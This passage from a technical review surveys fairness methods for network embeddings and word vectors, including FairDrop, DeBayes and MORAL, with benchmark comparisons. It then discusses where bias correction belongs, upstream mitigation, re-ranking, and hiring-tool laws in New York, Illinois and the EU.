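Fairwalk has done worse in other researchers' tests. Buyl and De Bie tried it on a co-authorship network of 3,980 computer scientists, with continent as the sensitive attribute, and it made no significant difference. They suggest that many of the scientists had co-authors only from their own continent, so there was no second group to choose and the walk stayed the same. This is a serious weakness, because Fairwalk then does least for the people most isolated from other groups.

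They also tried Fairwalk on MovieLens, a set of film ratings where links join users to films. It made users' gender easier to predict from their vectors, and it narrowed the demographic parity gap but made equal opportunity worse. MovieLens has no links between people, though, so it is a poor test of a method meant for friendship networks. *FairSNA* (Saxena, 2022), a survey of fairness in social network analysis, describes a later reweighting method that works with any embedding learned from random walks.

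### Removing links during training

Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), in *FairDrop*, change the network itself, but only temporarily. In each round of training, their program makes a copy of the network with some links missing and trains on that copy. A link survives with probability

½ + δ if it joins two groups, and ½ − δ if both people belong to the same group

With δ = 0, the program drops half of all links at random. With δ = ½, it keeps every link between groups and drops every link within them. For a man with nine male friends and one female friend, δ = 0.25 leaves an average of 2.25 men and 0.75 women, raising women's share of his friends from 10% to 25%.

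FairDrop adds almost no computation and works with both random walks and graph neural networks, which compute each person's vector from those of their neighbours. But if δ is high, someone whose friends all belong to their own group will have few links left for the model to learn from.

*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* tested FairDrop, among other methods, on classifying people rather than predicting links. In YAGO and DBpedia, two collections of facts drawn largely from Wikipedia, the task was to distinguish people in politics, government or education from people in the arts, and the sensitive attribute was whether someone's nationality was Western. In Wikidata, the task was to identify politicians, and the sensitive attribute was gender. The table compares an ordinary graph neural network with the same network trained with FairDrop. The gap is the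 difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, in percentage points. The second column shows the accuracy of giving everyone the more common label, calculated from the benchmark's counts of people.

| Dataset | Same guess for everyone | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, FairDrop | Gap, ordinary | Gap, FairDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 51.9% | 69.9% | 61.6% | 24.4 | 12.5 |
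| DBpedia | 61.1% | 54.9% | 56.0% | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Wikidata | 66.8% | 67.1% | 66.7% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pokec-z | 50.3% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| Credit | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.0% | 3.8 | 1.4 |

On YAGO, FairDrop halved the gap but lost about eight points of accuracy. On Pokec-z, a sample from a Slovak social network with region as the attribute, it widened the gap. The other three rows mean little, because the ordinary model was no better, or barely better, than giving everyone the same label, such as "politician", which would produce no gap. This also affects the benchmark's finding that some fairness methods widened the gap. One of them, FairSIN, raised the gap on Wikidata from 2.0 to 21.1 points, but it also raised accuracy to 73.0%, which shows that it was distinguishing between people.

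The trade-off mentioned earlier is clearer on knowledge graphs. Across all the methods and settings in the benchmark, the correlation between one accuracy measure and the gap was 0.68 to 0.87 on the three knowledge graphs, compared with −0.23 to 0.62 on the other six datasets. On the knowledge graphs, the rule for when to stop training accounted for 47% of the variation in the gap, almost as much as the choice of fairness method (48%). Results for fairness methods are therefore hardly comparable between papers that use different stopping rules.

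### Adding links

Users are unlikely to give up their friends for the sake of a fairer network, as Lu and colleagues point out. Their method, FairGuide, therefore only adds links, up to a fixed limit. Writing E for the existing links and E′ for the links afterwards, it looks for the network that

minimises bias(E′), provided that E′ contains all of E and at most Δ new links

Nobody knows in advance which applications will use the network, so FairGuide uses a stand-in task, dividing the network into communities, and tries to make the communities independent of the sensitive attribute. It estimates how much each possible new link would reduce the bias after the community detector is retrained, and picks the links with the largest effect. *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2020) presented an earlier method for choosing where to add links and compared it with adding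 links between groups at random.

Lu and colleagues prove that fair communities limit the bias in other tasks, by an amount that depends on how closely the communities match the other task's predictions. If the correlation between the communities and the predictions is 0.9, and the communities have no correlation with the attribute, the correlation between the predictions and the attribute can still be as high as √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. So the proof doesn't rule out considerable bias even under very favourable conditions. Lu and colleagues report good results across several tasks, but their method treats every added link as if both people had accepted it. In practice, users will ignore many suggestions, and may be most likely to ignore those that connect them with unfamiliar groups.

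### Keeping the attribute out of the vectors

DeBayes leaves the network alone and changes what the vectors need to represent. It builds on an embedding method that estimates the probability of the links G given the vectors Z with Bayes's rule:

P(G | Z) = P(Z | G) P(G) / P(Z)

The prior, P(G), contains what one knows about links before looking at the vectors, such as how many each member has. The vectors have to account for everything else.

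Suppose, for example, that two liberal blogs link to each other with probability 0.2, but a prior that ignores politics gives 0.1. The vectors then have to raise the odds of a link from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25, and training achieves this by placing liberal blogs close together. DeBayes instead trains with a prior that includes politics and already gives 0.2. The vectors don't have to change the odds for such a pair, so liberal blogs no longer need to be close together. To make predictions, DeBayes keeps these vectors but switches to the prior without politics, which gives 0.1.

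To build the biased prior, DeBayes requires that each member's expected number of links to every group equal the actual number:

Σ P(u links to v), over all v in group s = number of u's links to group s

The neutral prior applies the same requirement only to each person's total number of links. This works less well if one group has more links per person, because the totals then reveal something about a person's group. In that case, Buyl and De Bie suggest using only the overall density of the network.

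On MovieLens, classifiers predicted users' gender, age or occupation from DeBayes vectors no better than chance, and link prediction lost little accuracy. On the network of computer scientists, DeBayes only partly hid their continent, and a nonlinear classifier could still predict it well.

### Filters that users could switch on

In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) argue that a user who clicked a website button saying "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies" would expect the same recommendations whatever their gender. They achieve this by making the user's vector independent of gender, so that no score computed from it can depend on gender either.

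They train a separate filter for each sensitive attribute, a small neural network that takes in a vector and puts out a changed one. If a user asks the system to ignore a set of attributes S, it averages the outputs of those filters:

filtered vector of u = (1/|S|) Σ fₖ(vector of u), over all attributes k in S

The training is adversarial, like the gradient reversal described earlier. For each attribute, a classifier Dₖ tries to guess it from the filtered vector, and the filters train to reduce

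link prediction loss + λ Σ log Dₖ(true attribute, given the filtered vector)

Averaging the filters' outputs creates a problem, because the age filter's output might still contain information about gender. Bose and Hamilton therefore choose a random set of attributes in each round of training and run the classifiers for all of them on the average. The filters then learn to work together, even in combinations that never came up in training.

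They prove that the vectors lose all information about the attribute as λ grows without limit, provided that the networks are powerful enough and training succeeds. But giving everybody the same vector would also achieve this, so it matters how much accuracy remains. Buyl and De Bie found that the filters hid the attributes well, even the continents that DeBayes had failed to hide, but that link prediction became much less accurate.

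They also found that hiding gender in the vectors did not make the predicted links fully fair. On MovieLens, after either DeBayes or the filters were applied, gender could be predicted no better than by chance, yet neither method came close to the fairness of random recommendations. The shortfall is modest because the original gaps were small, but it fits the evidence from word embeddings that a bias score for the vectors isn't enough to tell how the application will behave.

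UGE (unbiased graph embedding), which Wang and colleagues published in 2022, is meant, like DeBayes, to learn the vectors that a network would have produced if the sensitive attribute had not influenced who linked to whom. One way it does this is by giving less weight to links that the attribute made more likely. Mattos and colleagues provide the best available comparison of UGE with Fairwalk.

### Comparing the methods

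Mattos and colleagues compared these methods with their own, called MORAL. It trains one link predictor for each kind of pair (two men, two women, one of each) and merges their three ranked lists. For each place in the final list, it takes the top remaining pair from whichever list brings the mix of kinds closest to the target. Oldenburg and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment and found several errors in the published code. For example, the code calculated the target mix from the number of people in each group instead of the number of pairs.

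The table gives NDKL, where lower is better, and the percentage of the top 1,000 recommended pairs that were real links. DetConstSort is an older method for rearranging ranked lists, first applied to LinkedIn's search for job candidates.

| Method | Tested by | Facebook | NBA | German | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwalk | Mattos | 0.06, 96% | 0.06, 55% | 0.11, 94% | 0.06, 100% |
| UGE | Mattos | 0.05, 97% | 0.07, 58% | 0.08, 69% | 0.80, 100% |
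| DetConstSort | Mattos | 0.15, 0% | 0.09, 21% | 0.04, 55% | 0.06, 0% |
| MORAL | Mattos | 0.04, 95% | 0.02, 80% | 0.03, 96% | 0.01, 100% |
| Fairwalk | Oldenburg | 0.02, 92% | 0.03, 53% | 0.03, 85% | 0.02, 100% |
| DetConstSort | Oldenburg | 0.02, 97% | 0.01, 75% | 0.02, 95% | 0.02, 100% |
| MORAL | Oldenburg | 0.01, 97% | 0.01, 75% | 0.01, 95% | 0.00, 100% |

UGE's NDKL was close to Fairwalk's on the first three datasets, but on German only 69% of its top recommendations were real links, compared with 94% of Fairwalk's. On Credit its NDKL was very high, so its top recommendations must have been mostly the wrong kinds of pairs. Oldenburg and colleagues did not retest UGE.

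The repetition supports the claim that MORAL has the lowest NDKL, but its lead is much smaller than the original results suggested. DetConstSort, which had seemed useless, was just as accurate as MORAL and almost as fair. MORAL also has an advantage on NDKL because it minimises the same divergence that NDKL measures. Oldenburg and colleagues checked this with another measure of exposure, and MORAL still did better. These results don't show that MORAL reduces segregation, because its target is the existing mix of links.

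### What the datasets can show about people

Many of these datasets provide little evidence about discrimination against people. In Citeseer, one of the five networks that Marey and colleagues used, the "sensitive attribute" is a field of research. Recommending too few links between two fields may be unhelpful, but it doesn't disadvantage a social group. Bose and Hamilton similarly used Freebase and treated its three most common entity labels, such as being an award nominee, as sensitive. They call this dataset semi-synthetic and use it mainly to test whether the filters work.

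The links in the German dataset join people with similar records rather than people who have a relationship, and the 2025 benchmark describes the links in Credit the same way. A recommender that predicts such links only recovers a similarity that researchers calculated. Among the real social networks in the comparison above, the Facebook network has 1,045 people and the network of NBA basketball players has 403.

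Pokec is larger, with more than 66,000 people in each of two samples, but it isn't clear what researchers have measured with it. Oldenburg and colleagues found that the sensitive attribute switches between gender and region in the text, tables and code of the paper by Mattos and colleagues. According to that paper's table of datasets, only 5% of the links join different groups. The figure probably refers to regions, because it would be very surprising if only 5% of friendships were between a man and a woman.

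Artificial networks avoid some of these problems because researchers can vary one property at a time. In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) generated a varied collection of these networks and found that the fairness of predicted links depended strongly on network structure. Even methods designed to be fair were sensitive to structural features other than homophily, so a result from one network may not hold in another with the same share of links within groups.

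Testing on stored data may also overstate how much accuracy a correction loses. Researchers hide some existing links and count a recommendation as correct if it matches one of them. Those friendships formed in an already divided network, perhaps with the help of an earlier recommender. If Fairwalk suggests someone from another group whom the user would have liked but never met, the suggestion counts as a mistake. The benefit of a correction is just as uncertain, because nobody in these experiments could accept or ignore a suggestion. Measuring the accuracy loss or the benefit would require showing different recommendations to different users and tracking which links they form.

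## Should bias be corrected in the data, the embedding or the decision?

When software makes decisions about people, the decision is usually the best place to correct bias, because it is the only place where a developer can control how many people from each group the software selects. Correcting the training data or the embedding can also help, but neither guarantees equal treatment. Some people doubt that anyone should change embeddings at all.

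### The argument that embeddings only mirror society

An embedding that links "nurse" with women is right about the labour market. Bolukbasi and colleagues discuss the objection to their debiasing method that embeddings should stay accurate, and that people who dislike what they reflect should try to change society instead. They answer that debiased embeddings might slightly reduce bias in society, and that software should at least not amplify it.

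Their example of amplification is a hypothetical search for computer science PhD students at Carnegie Mellon University. The university's directory has 127 student pages, nearly identical except for the names. If the vector for "John" is closer to computing terms than the vector for "Mary", the search engine will rank John's page above Mary's. But Mary is also a computer science PhD student, so the share of women among programmers is irrelevant to the search, and an association that is accurate about the group can still produce a wrong result for her.

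Translation can also amplify an imbalance. The first draft by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describes a test of Google Translate on Turkish, whose pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she". Across 50 occupations, the software translated "o" as "he" for most and "she" for about a quarter, and the gender associations of the word vectors predicted the choice almost perfectly. If 60% of the people in an occupation are men and the software always picks the more likely pronoun, it will use "he" every time.

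Embeddings also reflect society inaccurately in some respects. Garg and colleagues found that crowd workers' stereotypes predicted an embedding's gender scores better than employment figures did.

### What a correction removes

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues were sceptical of debiasing for a different reason, arguing that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". A program that uses old job advertisements to estimate whether men or women did the work needs the link between occupations and gender. The same link does harm in a program that judges job applicants, so no single version of the embedding suits both.

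They also object that ideas of prejudice vary over time and between cultures, and that prejudice can return through other clues after a correction. They would rather keep the software's picture of the world accurate and control how it acts, much as people can have biased associations and still choose to treat others fairly. In the published version, Caliskan and colleagues leave out the criticism of debiasing but still recommend that developers specify acceptable behaviour, for example as a mathematical condition on decisions.

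Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that a biased embedding's statistics can be useful in special cases, but recommend that developers "err on the side of neutrality" by default. The default matters because people who publish an embedding don't know who will use it. Everyone who downloads a corrected embedding gets the correction, but a rule applied when decisions are made protects people only if the developer of each application writes one.

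The earlier test of INLP on tweets showed that a correction lowers accuracy most when the attribute and the task's labels are correlated. Akbari and colleagues found the same with their own method. Erasing race from the vectors of tweets lowered sentiment accuracy by about one point when race and sentiment were unrelated in the data, but by almost 15 points when the data had an 80% imbalance. The warning about lost information therefore matters most where the stereotype is strongest, which is also where people most want a correction.

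### Which associations are legitimate, and who decides?

Nun, baritone, banker and nurse all had strong gender associations in Wikidata. A nun is female by definition, but a nurse can be a man, even though 90% of the nurses on record are women, and a banker can be a woman. Baritone is in between, because the word conventionally refers to a male voice, but some women sing in that range.

Deciding which words in a whole vocabulary are gender-specific takes many small judgements. Bolukbasi and colleagues started with words whose dictionary definitions contain a word such as "female" or "husband", then removed unsuitable ones by hand. "Mating", for example, has "female" in its definition but isn't specific to women. People usually associate "rabbi" with men, but some congregations have female rabbis. "Nursing" is neutral as a profession but not when it means breastfeeding. The researchers call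 the choice partly subjective and say that developers should ideally adapt the list to their application.

Whether a program may use an association depends on what the program does with it, even when the association is part of a word's definition. "Waitress" means a woman by definition, but on a résumé the word reveals the applicant's gender to software that should ignore it.

When the task is known, one can be more precise. He and colleagues separate what the permitted information reveals about an attribute from what the vectors reveal beyond that. In an earlier example, 90% of the women and 10% of the men were nurses. Someone who knows only people's occupations, and guesses that nurses are women, would rank a random woman above a random man with probability

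1/2 + |0.9 − 0.1| / 2 = 0.9

counting ties as half. No correction to the vectors can prevent this if the user may know people's occupations. A developer can only try to remove further clues to gender among people in the same occupation.

In practice, researchers and developers have mostly decided what to correct. Blodgett and colleagues ask them to state which behaviour of a system is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. A developer could meet that standard by writing "The bank's software ranks qualified women below equally qualified men, so the women miss out on interviews", but not by writing only "The vector for 'banker' leans male". Their own example is software that rates tweets in African American English as more offensive than other tweets. Most of the harm goes beyond lower accuracy on one dialect, because platforms may delete harmless posts, speakers may have to change how they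 write, and the ratings repeat an old prejudice that the dialect is bad English.

Blodgett and colleagues also want to involve the communities affected and to ask whether a system should exist at all. They point out that technical corrections usually take the system for granted and leave its developers in charge. Their advice doesn't cover what to do when the people consulted disagree, as women and men competing for the same jobs might.

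### Does an early correction make the final classifier fairer?

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether bias can be corrected once in a language model, before developers adapt it to their own tasks. They altered RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, in several ways and then fine-tuned each version for two tasks. One was to recognise occupations from the online biographies used in *Bias in Bios*, with pronouns removed. The other was to flag toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, a task in which classifiers often flag harmless comments that mention a group, such as gay people.

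One alteration subtracted bias directions from the word vectors. This weakened the model's associations between pronouns and occupations, as intended, but the finished classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. Even when the team multiplied the correction by 50, the gender gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the uncorrected model.

A more drastic change was to skip pre-training and start from random weights. Accuracy on the biographies fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the gaps still had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the ordinary model. Since this model was trained only on the biographies, the result is good evidence that the fine-tuning data alone can produce the pattern.

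A regression gave a similar result. A 10% increase in women's share of an occupation's biographies corresponded to a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's hit rate to men's. Changing the model's own bias by as much as the correction did for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5%. The model's associations mattered more for toxic comments than for biographies, but still less than the data.

Simple corrections to the data did not work well either. Equalising the number of women's and men's biographies in each occupation left the gaps almost unchanged. Deleting all comments that mentioned a group reduced the bias only in models without pre-training. The pre-trained model still labelled the one-word text "gay" as toxic, presumably because it had learned from the web that people use the word as an insult. In pronoun resolution, correcting either the vectors or the data removed much of the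 gap, but correcting only one left any bias that came from the other.

The study covers one model and two English classification tasks, and it corrected only the word vectors, not the layers above them. Other kinds of early correction may last longer. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tuned a whole language model with an objective that reduces bias, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it for another task without further correction. It reports that this was effective in tests that included hate speech detection and occupation prediction. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their results, since in both cases fine-tuning can overwrite what the model learned before.

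Correcting the vectors is also more useful if nobody retrains them afterwards. Akbari and colleagues used their nonlinear method, Obliviator, to erase gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies, and kept the language model fixed. The typical gap in hit rates fell from 0.157 to 0.046, but the demographic parity gap fell only from 0.020 to 0.015. Part of the improvement may come from lower accuracy, which leaves less room for a gap.

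### Equal averages, unequal selection

Even a correction that lasts can leave groups with very different chances of a favourable decision, because LEACE equalises only the groups' average scores, not the spread of those scores.

Suppose that scores in two groups follow normal distributions with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. An employer interviews everyone who scores above 2. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the mean, the selection rates are

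Group A: 1 − Φ(2/1) = 2.3%

Group B: 1 − Φ(2/2) = 15.9%

A member of group B is seven times as likely to get an interview. This could happen if the software has learned less about group A and therefore gives most of its members a score near the average. With a cut-off of 0, half of each group would pass. With a cut-off of −2, 97.7% of group A would pass, compared with 84.1% of group B. An auditor who compared only the average scores would find no difference. Comparing random pairs would also show no difference, because a random member of A outscores a random member of B exactly half the time.

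*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that classifiers with several categories can fail in another way. Suppose that women's vectors are split equally between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), but a linear classifier with four job categories can assign each of the four points to a different category, and a person's category then reveals their gender with certainty.

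The same paper proves that a two-category classifier can't leak a two-valued attribute like this if no cut-off on a linear score predicts the attribute better than chance. Equal averages aren't enough to meet that condition. If groups A and B are equally large, guessing "B" for everyone above 2 and "A" for everyone else is right 57% of the time.

### Changing the final ranking

Fair re-ranking leaves the scores alone and changes the order of the list. One simple rule for two groups of equal size is that the first k places must include at least k/2 people from each group, rounded down. The program fills the places in order, choosing the highest-scoring person whom the rule allows. Suppose the pool has four people from each group, with these scores:

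Group A: 0.74, 0.73, 0.72, 0.70

Group B: 0.71, 0.69, 0.66, 0.64

| Place | By score alone | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 0.74 | A, 0.74 |
| 2 | A, 0.73 | B, 0.71 |
| 3 | A, 0.72 | A, 0.73 |
| 4 | B, 0.71 | B, 0.69 |

If the employer interviews four people, two now come from each group, instead of three from group A and one from group B. The group A candidate who scored 0.72 loses an interview to the group B candidate who scored 0.69. Whether that is unfair depends on whether a gap of 0.03 reflects a difference in ability, and the margins in earlier experiments suggest that it may not.

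Re-ranking can enforce demographic parity exactly, whatever caused the imbalance, but it keeps the order within each group. If the software ranks group B's candidates inaccurately, re-ranking gives the group more interviews without directing them to the strongest candidates. Only better data or a better model can correct that order. The table compares re-ranking with corrections at earlier stages.

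| Where | What it can guarantee | Access needed | Group labels needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (swapping, scrubbing or rebalancing) | Balanced counts in the training data | The data, and the means to retrain | Lists of gendered words, or each person's group for rebalancing | Other clues remain, and a pre-trained model brings its own associations |
| Vectors (projection or erasure) | Equal group averages on the data used for fitting | The vectors | Word lists, or groups for a sample of people | Later training restores the gap, or the spreads differ |
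| Training (an adversary or a fairness penalty) | Usually nothing exact for new people | The training process and a known task | Groups for the training data | A new classifier still finds the attribute |
| Final ranking | Chosen shares of each group in the list | The scores and the list | Every candidate's group | Poor scores within a group stay poor |

Re-ranking needs the most sensitive information when it is used, because the program must know each candidate's group. LEACE needs group labels only for fitting. Some other vector methods need more, such as post-hoc orthogonalization, which according to He and colleagues requires the attribute for every vector a developer releases.

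The law can also restrict corrections made to the decision. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs based on race or sex. An American employer that re-ranked applicants by group might therefore break the law, but this rule would not apply to a social network that re-ranked friend suggestions.

### What the law requires of hiring tools

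New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers to measure bias but not to correct it. Mayuga (2025), the head of the city agency that enforces the law, told the city council that an employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, and that the employer must publish information about the audit. Under the city's rules, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. The law sets no minimum for this ratio.

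The ratio measures something close to demographic parity, so it can miss other failures. The first section's invented shortlist, which met demographic parity but badly failed equal opportunity, would get a perfect ratio of 1. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. In the example with unequal spreads, the median is 0 and half of each group lies above it, so the ratio is again 1, although it would be 0.14 at the cut-off the employer uses.

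The New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. The city has since promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. Illinois goes further than New York City in one respect. Since January 1, 2026, its human rights law has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, as well as requiring employers to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

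The European Union's AI Act classifies many hiring tools as high-risk. Its Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, promotion and dismissal, but not every AI system in a personnel department. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness measure or specify where in the system to correct bias.

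These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems under Annex III, which includes employment, from December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The later date of August 2, 2028 is for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, so it does not cover ordinary hiring software. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This should make it easier for developers to use the group labels that most corrections need.
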